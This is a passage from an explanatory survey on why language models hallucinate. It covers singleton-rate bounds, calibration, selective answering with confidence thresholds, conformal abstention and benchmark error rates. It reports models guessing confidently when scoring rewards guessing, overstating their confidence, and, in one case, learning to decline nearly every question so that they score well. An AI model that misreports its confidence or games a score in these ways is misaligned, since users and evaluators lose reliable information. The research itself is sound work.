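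- **Rejected valid texts.** Suppose these texts have a total probability of b in the training source. They make up b/2 of the test, so the proof has to find generation errors of about b. The source contains no errors, so b is also the total probability it gives to everything below the threshold. The model gives at least b − δ to the texts down there. At most |V| of them are valid, each with a probability of no more than 1/|E|, so together they account for at most |V| / |E|. The rest, at least b − δ − |V| / |E|, falls on errors.

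Adding the two cases gives the theorem. It holds for language models of any architecture, including those that don't write one word at a time.

### Why pretraining keeps δ small

A model can be free of errors if δ is large enough. *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them* (Horokh and Rizzo, 2026), a set of notes on a lecture by Kalai, checks the theorem on a model that always outputs "I don't know". The model gives that phrase a probability of 1, so it is the only text above the threshold. But the phrase is rare in the training source, so δ is close to 1 and the theorem permits an error rate of zero.

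Pretraining would quickly change such a model. Suppose the texts above the threshold make up 70% of the training source, but a model gives them a total probability of only 60%. Raising their probabilities by the same factor, and lowering the others to compensate, would reduce the loss. Kalai and colleagues show that the loss changes at a rate of exactly δ when this adjustment begins. If δ isn't zero, the model can still improve, so δ is at or near zero once training has reached a minimum. This assumes only that the model is flexible enough to make the adjustment.

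A small δ is a modest requirement, because a model that gave every text the same probability would meet it without knowing any language. Developers can measure δ by comparing how often training texts and generated texts exceed the threshold.

A perfect copy of the training source would make no errors and would be calibrated, but learning one would take an impossibly large amount of data. The interesting case is a model trained on a large but finite amount.

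### Estimating what the training data leave out

With finite data, some facts in the source are missing from the training set. Their total probability is called the missing mass, and it is the chance that the next example from the source will contain a fact the training data didn't. It can't be observed directly, but Alan Turing found a way to estimate it, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953. The estimate is the fraction of training examples that appear exactly once.

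Suppose a training set states Einstein's birthday five times, Marie Curie's three times, and those of two unknown people once each. If we remove one of these ten statements at random, there is a 20% chance that the other nine don't contain it, because only the two unknown people's birthdays appear once. The next statement from the same source is like the removed one, except that we compare it with ten statements instead of nine, so the chance that it will be new is also about 20%.

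Ten statements are too few for a reliable estimate, but the estimate improves quickly as statements are added. An estimate from 100 million statements has a 99% probability of being within 0.06 percentage points of the truth, according to the guarantee that Kalai and colleagues use. This holds however common or rare the individual facts are.

The singleton rate, which some papers call the monofact rate, is the fraction of examples that appear once. Because it is a fraction of examples rather than of people, the rate in the small training set is 20%, even though half of the people in it appear only once.

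### The singleton bound

Kalai and colleagues use what they call arbitrary facts to turn the missing mass into a hallucination rate. Each question about these facts has one correct answer, which is random and unrelated to the answers to other questions. "I don't know" is also always valid.

If a question never appears with an answer in the training data, the model has no information about that answer. The result would be the same if someone drew the correct answer at random after training had ended. On average, the classifier therefore does no better than chance on such questions and gets half of them wrong. Theorem 1 doubles this, so the generation error is at least about as large as the missing mass, which the singleton rate estimates. With N training examples, the full bound, which holds with at least 99% probability, is:

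hallucination rate ≥ singleton rate − 2 / (wrong answers per question) − (35 + 6 ln N) / √N − δ

For example, a perfectly calibrated model might be trained on 100 million examples about birthdays, with a singleton rate of 20% and 364 wrong dates per person. The second term is then 2/364, or 0.0055, and the third is (35 + 110.5) / 10,000, or 0.0146. The model must therefore hallucinate at a rate of at least 0.20 − 0.0055 − 0.0146, or about 18%.

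Because of the square root, the bound is useful only with a lot of data. The table keeps the singleton rate at 20% and changes only the number of examples.

| Training examples | Third term | Lower bound on hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| 10 thousand | 0.903 | None |
| 1 million | 0.118 | 7.7% |
| 100 million | 0.015 | 18.0% |
| 10 billion | 0.002 | 19.3% |

A calibrated model can come close to the lower bound. Kalai and colleagues describe one that memorises every answer in the training data. On other questions, it abstains as often as the source does and otherwise picks an answer at random. With 100 million examples, its hallucination rate is at most 20.1%, so the lowest possible rate for a calibrated model is between 18.0% and 20.1%.

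These percentages are averages, with each question weighted by how often it appears in the training source. The errors are very unevenly spread. The memorising model is always right about Einstein's birthday but nearly always wrong when it states the birthday of someone who wasn't in its training data.

Adding "I don't know" to the training text doesn't prevent false statements, because a calibrated model gives that answer only as often as it appears in the text and still guesses the rest of the time.

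### Birthdays, capital cities and spelling

The theory predicts very different error rates for different kinds of statement. The capital of France is as arbitrary as a birthday, since no rule connects "France" with "Paris", but it appears very often in the training data. The singleton rate for capitals is close to zero, so the bound gives no reason to expect errors, and models rarely get them wrong.

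Misspellings are rare for a different reason. "Greatings" may never have appeared in the training data, but a model can reject it because English spelling follows patterns. Horokh and Rizzo express this difference using the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of a set of possible rules, which is the largest number of yes-or-no questions that the rules could answer in every possible combination. For birthdays, the questions might be whether Anna was born on 1 May and whether Ben was. Every combination of answers is possible, so the VC dimension is at least as large as the number of people. Grammar allows far fewer combinations because if "the keys are" is correct, "the doors are" is too. A learner needs fewer examples when the VC dimension is lower.

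The singleton rate doesn't explain invented references to books and articles as well. Kalai and Vempala point out that authors and publishers want people to find their work, so a title usually appears in several places, such as a personal web page, a library index and other papers. The singleton rate should therefore be low, yet invented references are among the best-known hallucinations. This doesn't contradict the bound, which is only a lower limit on the hallucination rate, but something else must cause these errors. Models may have too little capacity to store all the titles along with everything else, a problem that a database built from the same training text wouldn't have.

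Models also make errors about things that follow simple rules. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 each time, but the right answer is 1. A suitable program can count letters easily, but a language model receives text as whole tokens, not individual letters. Theorem 1 covers these errors as well, since a model that represents a problem badly will also classify answers badly. These errors don't come from missing facts, and a better model could avoid them.

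### Why giving up calibration is not enough

Because the bound subtracts miscalibration, it is lower for a badly calibrated model. Such a model can still make many errors, since miscalibration can also come from bad guesses. For example, a model that gives 1 January as the birthday of everyone it doesn't know is very badly calibrated, because it puts all its probability on one date, and it gets nearly all of those birthdays wrong.

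Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, looked for the simplest property that makes hallucination unavoidable in Kalai and Vempala's framework. They call it innovation, which means giving nonzero probability to statements outside the training data. Suppose at most K statements are true and the training data leave out |U| plausible statements. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − K/|U|, a model that innovates has some chance of producing a falsehood.

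The framework assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. At most K of the |U| unseen statements are true, so the chance that any given one the model might produce is true is at most K/|U|. With a million true statements and a trillion unseen ones, that is one in a million.

This shows only that the model can produce a falsehood, perhaps very rarely. A second result, using the same numbers, gives a 99% probability that at least 99.99% of the model's innovation falls on false statements. Neither result involves calibration. A model can spread its probability over many new statements or concentrate it on one, but both fail because it can't distinguish true ones from false ones. In this framework, a model can avoid hallucination entirely only by never saying anything new.

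That conclusion depends heavily on how the framework defines truth. It counts a statement as true if the source of the training data could produce it, and as a hallucination otherwise. Das and Srivastava note that, for a model trained on Wikipedia, this makes everything in Wikipedia true and everything else false. A true statement that Wikipedia omits would therefore count as a hallucination. Kalai and colleagues' version avoids this problem by starting with a set of valid texts and assuming only that the training source contains no invalid ones.

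The assumption that unseen statements are equally plausible is also too strong for anything that follows rules. A model may never have seen "348 + 271 = 619", but it can work out that this is more plausible than "348 + 271 = 620". Kalai and Vempala exclude such cases from their theory and say there is no statistical reason for models to hallucinate about them. Das and Srivastava allow some variation. If no unseen statement is more than 1,000 times as likely to be true as the average one, their one-in-a-million chance rises to one in a thousand. This still doesn't cover arithmetic, because a model that has learned the rules can be certain of the answer.

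Their own experiments don't help much with this problem. They trained very simple models, which predict each word from the one to six words before it, on 2,350 customer reviews. A person and four large language models judged whether each generated text could be a review. The share of texts that failed this test closely tracked the share that were new. But the test measures whether a text makes sense as a review, not whether it is true, and such simple models often write nonsense when they write something new.

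### Why true training data are not enough

Das and Srivastava assume that the model can't tell which unseen statements are true. Wu, Grama and Szpankowski (2025) prove in *No Free Lunch* that true training data alone isn't enough for a learner to tell. This holds even when the learner only has to choose between two models, one of which never hallucinates.

The "statements" are numbers between 0 and 1. The Low model outputs random numbers below 0.5, and the High model outputs random numbers above 0.5. There are two possible worlds:

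| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Valid numbers below 0.5 | All of them | A million random points |
| Valid numbers above 0.5 | A million random points | All of them |
| Model that is always right | Low | High |
| Model that is always wrong | High | Low |

In both worlds, the training examples are all valid numbers, half below 0.5 and half above. In World A, the High model is wrong every time because a number picked at random from infinitely many has no chance of being one of the million points.

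A learner who sees 100 examples will find about 50 in each half, scattered at random. The only clue would be a repeated number, which could come only from the half with a million valid points. With about 50 draws from a million points, the chance of a repeat is around 0.1%. More examples would eventually produce repeats, but the same problem arises in a world with more points. Wu and colleagues prove that for every learning method and every number of examples, there is a world of this kind in which the method picks the wrong model more than a third of the time. In those cases, the model it picks is always wrong even though all of the training examples are true.

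The example is artificial, but language models face the same difficulty. True examples show a learner some valid statements, but not where the boundary between valid and invalid statements lies. A learner free to choose any model could avoid errors by choosing one that only repeats the training examples, but that model would never say anything new.

To do better, the learner needs some prior knowledge of what the truth can look like. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm started with a list of languages that included the right one. Wu and colleagues prove a similar positive result for any collection of possible truths with finite VC dimension. Their learner keeps every possible truth that fits the training data, then chooses a model that is nearly error-free under all of them. With enough examples, it can make the hallucination rate arbitrarily low while still producing as much new material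 as the source does.

This method takes far too much computation to use in practice. It also helps little with birthdays, where the VC dimension grows with the number of people. The learner here can choose any model, and restricting that choice can make even a simple problem impossible. Wu and colleagues give an example with two possible truths of 100 statements each, which share one statement. If the training data contains only that statement, a learner that must choose between a model of one truth and a model of the other can only guess.

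Their result suggests that developers need to add information about truth from a source other than examples of true text. Wu and colleagues compare this to training with human ratings, in which people mark a model's wrong answers.

### When some unseen statements are more plausible

If all unseen statements were equally likely to be true, a model could make a scientific discovery only by extraordinary luck. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) raises this objection and instead assumes that unseen statements divide into a small "frontier" of plausible candidates and a vast number of arbitrary ones. A new chemical formula that resembles known materials would belong to the frontier.

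A model that makes claims beyond what people already know will still make errors, at a rate that depends on how plausible those claims are. If each claim has a 50% chance of being true, the model will produce, on average, one falsehood for every discovery. If each has a 10% chance, it will produce nine falsehoods for every discovery. Making only claims with a 90% chance gives nine discoveries for every falsehood, but these discoveries will tend to be small steps beyond existing knowledge.

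A high singleton rate can also be a good sign, because it means that much of the source is missing from the training data, and some of what is missing can be discovered. To test this, Uzunoglu and colleagues fine-tuned two open models, gpt-oss-20b and gemma-3-12b, to propose materials with given properties. They varied how many training examples came from a chemical system (a set of elements, such as iron and oxygen) that appeared only once. They tested the models on materials that first appeared in a public database after the training data ended.

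Both models found more of the new materials as this share rose, and the same happened in a second task, which asked for changes to DNA sequences. Discoveries by gpt-oss-20b still increased when the researchers kept the number of chemical systems at 5,000 and changed only how many appeared once. They kept the number fixed because a set with more singletons usually also covers more systems, which could have explained the result.

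In another test with gpt-oss-20b, on unseen materials from the same database snapshot as the training data, hallucinations rose along with discoveries, as the theory predicts. These experiments count rare groups of materials, not individual facts, so they don't measure the same singleton rate as the birthday bound. They do show that equal plausibility is a poor assumption for science. It remains a good assumption for birthdays, because any date is about as plausible as another for a stranger's birthday.

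### Tests of the bound on small models

The most direct test of the link between singletons and hallucination is in Miao and Kearns's *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025). They first trained models that predict each item in a list only from the item before it. The training data were 10,000 facts about films, each listing an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year. The models often combined parts of different films into a false statement. As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false statements rose from about 0% to about 50%.

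Hallucination rose less than the singleton rate because miscalibration, which the bound subtracts, also rose. Miao and Kearns found that the exact relationship varied a lot with model type, model size and data. The singleton rate therefore predicts whether hallucination will rise or fall better than it predicts the exact level.

They then fine-tuned small transformers on invented biographies, and again found less hallucination when fewer facts appeared only once. They also deliberately made a model less calibrated by repeating some training examples so that it became overconfident about them. In the T5-Small model, repeating 5% of the examples ten times near the end of training cut hallucination by roughly 40%. The model's accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same, whereas without the repetition it would have kept improving slowly.

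This remedy does not work reliably. In two versions of GPT-2, whose design is closer to that of today's chatbots, repeating examples near the end of training made hallucination worse, while repeating them at the start reduced it by 8–10%. Repeating them at both the start and the end had little effect on any of the models. Miao and Kearns also warn that a model may bring up the repeated facts too often, so part of the gain may come from less varied output.

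The evidence for the effect of singletons is good but comes from experiments on small models with artificial facts. The journal's two reviewers were Kalai and Vempala, who developed the theory that the experiments tested. The test is hard to repeat on leading chatbots because their developers rarely publish the training data.

### What later training can change

The singleton bound applies to a chatbot only while it is calibrated, and post-training can make it less so. Kalai and Vempala reproduce OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on a multiple-choice exam. Before reinforcement learning, the model's probabilities closely matched how often its answers were right. Afterwards, they matched less closely, and OpenAI reported that the training had reduced hallucination. This fits the theory, but the exam measures calibration only on the answers it offers, while the theory concerns the probabilities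 of everything the model might write.

The difference matters because the miscalibration that the theory requires can be harmless. A model that has memorised every birthday in its training data and says "I don't know" about everyone else never states a false birthday. If the training source always gives a date and the missing mass is 20%, this model abstains on 20% of the questions, all of which the source would have answered. Its δ is then 20%, which brings the lower bound below zero. Das and Srivastava's result doesn't rule out this model either, because it never states a fact that its training data didn't contain.

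A model that says so when it doesn't know a birthday is miscalibrated only relative to its training text, in which people seldom write that they don't know one. It isn't overconfident in the ordinary sense. This is why Kalai and colleagues write that models "should be poorly calibrated" after post-training. Next-word prediction alone won't produce such a model, so developers have to reward abstention at a later stage, but many of the tests they use reward guessing.

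## Answering only when confidence is high enough

A model that can say "I don't know" needs a rule for when to say it. The usual rule, called selective answering, is to answer only when the chance of being right is above a confidence threshold. The right threshold depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer.

### The threshold rule

Suppose a right answer scores 1, an abstention scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −L, where L is the error penalty. If a model has a probability p of being right, its average score for answering is:

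p − L × (1 − p)

Suppose a correct answer scores 1 point, a wrong answer loses L points and abstaining scores zero. If a model's answer has probability p of being correct, its expected score is above zero when p > L / (1 + L). With no penalty, the threshold is zero, so any guess with a chance of being right is worth making. A penalty of 1 puts the threshold at 50%, a penalty of 3 at 75% and a penalty of 9 at 90%.

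The idea is older than language models. Kalai and colleagues trace it to a 1970 paper on when a recognition system should decline to classify something, and many school exams use the same kind of penalty. Kalai and colleagues also give an equivalent version without negative scores. If a correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention 0.9, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 90%.

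In the following example, a model faces 100 questions. It can answer all of them, or only the 60 it is surest about.

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score at penalty 0 | Score at penalty 1 | Score at penalty 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | 75 | 25 | 0 | 75 | 50 | −150 |
| Answers the 60 surest | 57 | 3 | 40 | 57 | 54 | 30 |

The two policies differ only on the 40 less certain questions, where the model would get 18 right and 22 wrong. That is 45% accuracy, so answering all of them raises the score only if the threshold is below 45%, which means a penalty below about 0.82 per wrong answer.

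Abstaining on the 40 questions cuts the share of given answers that are wrong from 25% to 5%. A user still can't tell which three of the 60 answers are wrong. Raising the threshold further would remove some of those errors, but also more of the 57 right answers.

No single penalty for wrong answers suits every question. In Kalai and colleagues' example, making up the meaning of an acronym does less harm than misstating how many people an elevator can carry. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models only rank a right answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one. Any penalty above zero fits that ranking, so the confidence threshold for answering could be anywhere between 0 and 100%.

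### Why accuracy scores reward guessing

Most tests of language models report accuracy, the share of questions answered correctly. Scoring by accuracy is the same as setting the penalty to 0, so the model that answers everything in the example beats the more careful one 75 to 57.

Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best choice under this kind of scoring, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. One of those answers must be right, so at least one has some chance of earning a point, while "I don't know" earns none. Even a blind guess at a stranger's birthday is right about once in 365 attempts.

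"Why Language Models Hallucinate" looked at ten influential tests and found only one, WildBench, that gives any credit for admitting uncertainty. WildBench uses a language model to grade replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Under its instructions, a reply that doesn't help the user gets 3 or 4 points, while a fair reply that contains hallucinations can get 5 or 6. So even this test may favour making something up over admitting uncertainty.

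Developers use these scores to choose training data and methods, and to decide which model to release. A technique that makes a model answer "I don't know" instead of guessing can therefore appear to make the model worse. Kalai and colleagues argue that adding tests for hallucination won't change this while the main tests still reward guessing.

Some evaluators have started to change the main tests. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy on the firm's hard factual questions makes up 10% of its overall index, and avoiding hallucinations on them makes up another 5%. Its version of a legal-work test gives no credit to a document that contains a material hallucination, even if the document meets every other requirement. But another 10% of the index comes from HLE-Diamond, a difficult exam scored only on accuracy.

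### Telling the model the penalty

Kalai and colleagues propose including the scoring rule in the question, which they call an open rubric. For example, a right answer might earn 1 point and a wrong one lose 1, so the model should abstain if it is less than 50% likely to be right. When there is no penalty for a wrong answer, the question includes instructions to make a best guess.

They tested the idea in February 2026 on SimpleQA's 4,326 questions, using Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, to see whether the scoring would encourage a developer to adopt a simple check against hallucination. In this check, the model answers the question twice, independently, and then judges whether its two answers agree. It gives the first answer if they do and abstains otherwise.

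In the first part of the experiment, the questions didn't mention scoring. The error rates in this table are calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Right, alone | Right, with check | Wrong, alone | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

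The check removed about two thirds of the errors for three models and a third for Opus. It also lowered accuracy for all four, because between a fifth and a third of the answers it held back were right. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the check. For example, GPT-5 gave 7 fewer right answers per 100 questions, which lowered its accuracy from 0.49 to 0.42, but it also made 30 fewer errors.

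In the second part, each question stated the penalty, and the check improved every model's score:

| Model | Penalty 0, alone | Penalty 0, with check | Penalty 1, alone | Penalty 1, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The results at penalty 0 come from a different check and are not evidence that abstaining helps. Abstaining is pointless when errors carry no penalty, so the model chose the better of its two answers instead. The small gains show that a second attempt helps a little.

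The penalty also accounted for much of the improvement even when it wasn't stated. When Kalai and colleagues applied a penalty of 1 to the answers from the first part, the check raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.28. But stating the penalty let the models adapt to it. Without the check, GPT-5's score rose from 0.05 to 0.18, and Opus, which had declined about a third of the questions, raised its accuracy from 0.37 to 0.46 when the question told it to guess.

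In a smaller comparison, GPT-5-mini and the older o4-mini first answered questions without instructions about scoring. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and o4-mini got 20.6%, mostly because GPT-5-mini declined to answer 63.2% of the questions. With instructions to guess, GPT-5-mini did slightly better than o4-mini, with 21.8% against 20.2%, so its first score had understated how many it could answer correctly.

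When told to guess, GPT-5-mini answered about 62 more questions per 100, but its accuracy rose by only about 6 percentage points. Roughly nine in ten of the extra answers were wrong, so abstaining had usually avoided an error.

Stating a high penalty didn't make the models abstain often enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have scored higher by never answering. A negative score at penalty 9 means that fewer than 90% of the answers a model gave were right, although it was instructed to answer only when its confidence was above 90%. The models tended to abstain more as the stated threshold rose, but they overestimated their accuracy.

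### Estimating the chance of being right

The threshold rule needs a value for p, and a language model doesn't provide a reliable one. The probability it gives to a sentence depends on the wording as well as the facts. For example, a model might split its probability between "21 May 1925" and "May 21, 1925" even when it gives almost none to any other date.

One way around this is to ask the model the same question several times and see how often its answers agree. The check in the SimpleQA experiment does this with two samples, the fewest possible.

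Suppose a model gives the right answer 60% of the time and a different wrong answer each time it errs. If it answers only when two samples agree, it avoids nearly all its errors, because two samples almost never agree on a wrong answer. But both samples are right only 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the time, so the share of questions it answers correctly falls from 60% to 36%. Taking ten samples would lose fewer right answers, since the right answer would appear about six times and the wrong ones would rarely repeat.

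Taking more samples doesn't help when the model makes the same mistake consistently. If it repeats a popular myth 80% of the time, two samples will agree on the myth 64% of the time. If you take ten samples, about eight will repeat it, and the myth will look like a confident answer. DeepSeek-V3 always answered that "DEEPSEEK" has two or three Ds, so two samples would often have agreed on a wrong count. Agreement measures how stable an answer is, so it works well for catching wrong birthdays that the model guessed because it never learned the right ones, since those guesses tend to vary, but poorly for catching errors that it learned.

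**Semantic entropy.** With several samples, software has to decide which answers count as the same. Semantic entropy groups them by meaning, often by asking a second model whether each answer implies the other, and then measures how widely the answers spread over the groups:

entropy = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of samples in group i. Suppose a model answers ten times when asked for the painter Stefan Gierowski's date of birth. Eight answers give 21 May 1925, in four wordings used twice each, and the other two give two different dates. Grouped by meaning, the shares are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and the entropy is 0.92 bits. Counting each wording separately would raise the entropy to 2.52 bits and make the model look far less certain than it is. Ten identical answers have an entropy of zero, and ten different dates have an entropy of 3.32 bits.

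Developers still have to use questions with known answers to measure how often answers at each entropy level are correct, because entropy isn't a probability of being right. The method also has the same weakness as sampling, because entropy is low when a model confidently repeats a myth.

**Stated confidence.** Asking a model how sure it is takes much less computation than sampling ten answers. On Humanity's Last Exam, the source of HLE-Diamond, models state their confidence on every question. Kalai and colleagues report that in mid-2025 all published scores on it were below 30% and most models had calibration errors above 70%. Those models must have been nearly certain of their answers, most of which were wrong.

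Developers can correct overconfidence if it is consistent. If a model is right 70% of the time when it reports 95% confidence, and 40% of the time when it reports 80%, software can replace the 95% with 70% and the 80% with 40%. But if the model reports 95% for everything, no adjustment can separate its right answers from its wrong ones. For selective answering, it matters more that higher numbers go with better answers than that the numbers are accurate.

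A model can have a low calibration error and still hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that always answers wrongly and always reports 0% confidence has a calibration error of zero. Users would be protected from its wrong answers only if they read the reported confidence.

Developers can also train a model to abstain when it is unlikely to be right. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many answers, and training makes the rewarded ones more probable. Suppose the model has a 30% chance of answering each of ten questions correctly. If a right answer earns 1 point and everything else earns 0, guessing on all ten earns 3 points on average and abstaining earns none, so training teaches the model to guess. If a wrong answer loses 1 point instead, guessing earns 3 − 7 = −4 points on average, so training teaches it to abstain. Developers don't have to tell the model its chance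 of being right, because the rewards already reflect it.

Next-word training does not teach a model to withhold answers when its confidence is low. Withholding them targets errors on facts that appear once or never in the training data, which the singleton bound makes unavoidable for a calibrated model. But a model trained with a single penalty for wrong answers learns a single confidence threshold, which will be too high for a pub quiz or too low for a question about a drug dose. Training with a range of stated penalties, as in the open-rubric questions, could teach it to adjust its threshold.

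If the penalty for wrong answers is too high relative to what a model knows, the easiest thing for it to learn is to decline every question. On the original version of Artificial Analysis' test of factual questions, the small model MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest hallucination rate, at 1%. That rate is weak evidence of how much the model knows, since a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero.

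### What conformal methods guarantee

All of these methods produce a score, but someone still has to choose the cut-off for answering. Conformal methods set it using questions with known answers and come with a mathematical guarantee. They work with any score, however crude. Kalai and colleagues cite a 2024 method called conformal abstention, which uses agreement between sampled answers as the score.

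Suppose a developer wants at most 5% of questions to receive a wrong answer. The procedure has three steps:

1. Collect 999 questions like those users will ask, run the model on them, and record its confidence score and whether each answer is right.
2. Find the lowest cut-off at which the model gives no more than 49 wrong answers to these questions.
3. Use that cut-off for new questions.

The new question brings the total to 1,000, and 5% of 1,000 is 50. The number is 49 because one of those 50 places is reserved in case the answer to the new question is wrong.

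The proof compares the developer's cut-off with an imagined one, chosen by someone who knows the answers to all 1,000 questions. The imagined cut-off is the lowest that lets through at most 50 wrong answers. The developer's cut-off lets through at most 49 among the 999 questions, and the new question can add only one, so the total is also at most 50. The developer's cut-off is therefore at least as strict as the imagined one, and any wrong answer that passes it would also pass the imagined one. If the new question comes from the same source as the others, it is equally likely to be any of the 1,000. At most 50 of these have wrong answers that pass the imagined cut-off, so the chance that the new question gets a wrong answer past the developer's cut-off is at most 5%.

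This method doesn't require the model to be calibrated, or the developer to know anything about how the model works. If the confidence score is useless, the cut-off rises until the model answers very few questions.

However, the guarantee limits wrong answers as a share of all questions, including those the model doesn't answer. If the model answers 200 of the 999 questions and gets 49 of them wrong, it stays within the 5% limit even though about a quarter of its answers are false. A developer can instead target the error rate among the answers given, but this requires a different procedure because that rate doesn't always fall as the cut-off rises.

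The 5% limit also applies only to the average across subjects. If three quarters of the questions are about geography and a quarter are about medicine, a model could meet the limit with no errors on geography and a 20% error rate on medicine. Someone who asks only about medicine would then get four times as many errors as the limit implies. Developers can set a separate cut-off for each subject, but they need enough test questions in each.

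The guarantee also fails if users' questions differ from the test questions. This can happen when the news changes, a product reaches a new country, or people learn that the assistant is good at law and start asking it harder legal questions. Even when the guarantee holds, it gives only the error rate for answers that pass the cut-off, and doesn't show that a particular answer is true. The error rate is useful to the company running the service but less useful to a patient asking about one dose.

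### Current error rates without tools

The AA-Omniscience test from Artificial Analysis measures how models handle questions without looking anything up. The current version, 1.1, has 3,000 questions. Another language model grades each answer as correct, incorrect, partly correct or not attempted. The hallucination rate is the percentage of incorrect answers among all those not graded correct. The net score is the percentage correct minus the percentage incorrect, which is the threshold rule's score at a penalty of 1.

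On Artificial Analysis' leaderboard, Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, at 79%, and the highest net score, at 67. Two Google models, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, have the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. The published figures imply that Fable 5.2 answers about 12% of the questions incorrectly, and the two Gemini models no more than about 4%. But the Gemini models have lower net scores than Fable 5.2, so they can't answer more than about two thirds of the questions correctly.

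Which is better depends on the penalty. At a penalty of 9 points per error, Fable 5.2 would score 79 − 9 × 12 = −29, which is lower than the zero it would get by abstaining on every question. A model with a 4% hallucination rate would score above zero if it got at least 30% of the questions right. The comparison is a little unfair because Fable 5.2 was not told about the penalty, and it might have abstained more if it had been.

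These rates can change quickly. In late 2025, The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that only four of 40 models had a net score above zero. Gemini 3 Pro came first, with a score of 13, despite a hallucination rate of 88%. The questions have changed since then, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but the new questions can't plausibly explain a fall from 88% to 4% among Google's models.

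Newer models haven't always moved in that direction. The table compares three models from summer 2026 with their predecessors on the original version of the test.

| Newer model | Older model | Change in accuracy | Older model's hallucination rate | Newer model's hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | +7 points | 36% | 50% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Fable 5 | +2 points | 64% | 73% |
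| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | +4 points | 92% | 51% |

Opus 5 has more factual knowledge than Opus 4.8 but also answers more often when it is uncertain, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). Artificial Analysis (2026) also found that Fable 5.1 gave more right answers than Fable 5 but enough additional wrong ones to leave its net score unchanged. Fable 5.1 is therefore the better model if a wrong answer does less harm than a right answer does good, and the worse one if it does more. *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra gave both more right answers and fewer wrong ones, so a change in its confidence threshold can't fully explain the improvement.

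The hallucination rate leaves out correct answers, so a rate of 51% doesn't mean that half of a model's answers are false. OpenAI's own figure for GPT-6 Astra was 4.2% in an early version of its launch announcement and 2% after publication, as Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) found from archived copies. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol also fell, from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers reflected its best estimate. The 2% and 51% figures for Astra differ because they measure different things.

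Artificial Analysis' rate can also rise when a model improves. Out of 100 questions, Fable 5.2 gets about 79 right and 12 wrong, and declines or partly answers 9, so its rate is 12 out of 21, or 57%. If it learned the answer to one of the questions it now declines, its rate would rise to 12 out of 20, or 60%, without any new errors. In the firm's overall index, the higher rate would slightly outweigh the extra right answer, so the model's score would drop. This drop happens only to models that already get most questions right, which are the ones in contention for first place.

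### Would users accept it?

A chatbot that declines 40 out of 100 questions may lose users to one that always answers. How much users miss when it declines depends on how often the withheld answers were right. Only about one in ten was right for GPT-5-mini, compared with about one in three for Gemini 3 Pro with the agreement check. A user who can easily verify an answer might well prefer to see Gemini's withheld answers.

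Instead of guessing confidently or simply refusing, a model can ask for more context or offer a guess labelled as one. Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for and got three different expansions, all wrong. A reliable human assistant might have asked where the user came across the abbreviation. A labelled guess helps a user who wants a lead to follow up. Scoring that treats every reply as right, wrong or abstained has no category for "I would guess 1925", and Kalai and colleagues accept that their three categories are too simple for this.

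In a long reply, a model should apply the confidence threshold to each claim. If a biography would have twenty solid claims and two doubtful ones, the model shouldn't refuse to write it. It can leave out the doubtful claims or mark them, but this requires a confidence estimate for each claim, and sampling takes more computation as the reply gets longer.

The other objection is that people don't state a penalty for wrong answers when they ask a chatbot a real question, such as when a shop closes. Kalai and colleagues concede this and say that tests without a stated penalty are closer to how people use these systems. A model that does well when the penalty is stated might still guess when it isn't.

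In many products, though, the developer could state the confidence threshold instead of the user. A company that runs a drug information service knows that errors can be harmful and can put a 95% threshold in the instructions it sends with every request, while the developer of a quiz app can tell the same model to guess. This works only if the model follows the threshold, and the four models that scored below zero at high penalties did not.

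A confidence threshold is harder to set for a general-purpose assistant, because one conversation can move from a crossword clue to a child's fever. The model has to infer the stakes from each question. Kalai and colleagues suggest that tests could measure this ability by using an unstated penalty for errors that depends on the context, provided that people can agree on how bad each error is. People would probably agree about a misread elevator sign or a wrong dose, but a teacher and a pupil might choose very different thresholds for a slightly wrong date in a school essay.

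## Giving the model sources and checking what it says

Retrieval can prevent errors while letting the model answer more questions, whereas a confidence threshold prevents errors by leaving questions unanswered. GPT-5 got about half of the SimpleQA questions right from memory when Kalai and colleagues tested it. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) report in *HALLUHARD* that its accuracy reaches 95.1% with reasoning and web search. Users can also check the answer against the retrieved text.

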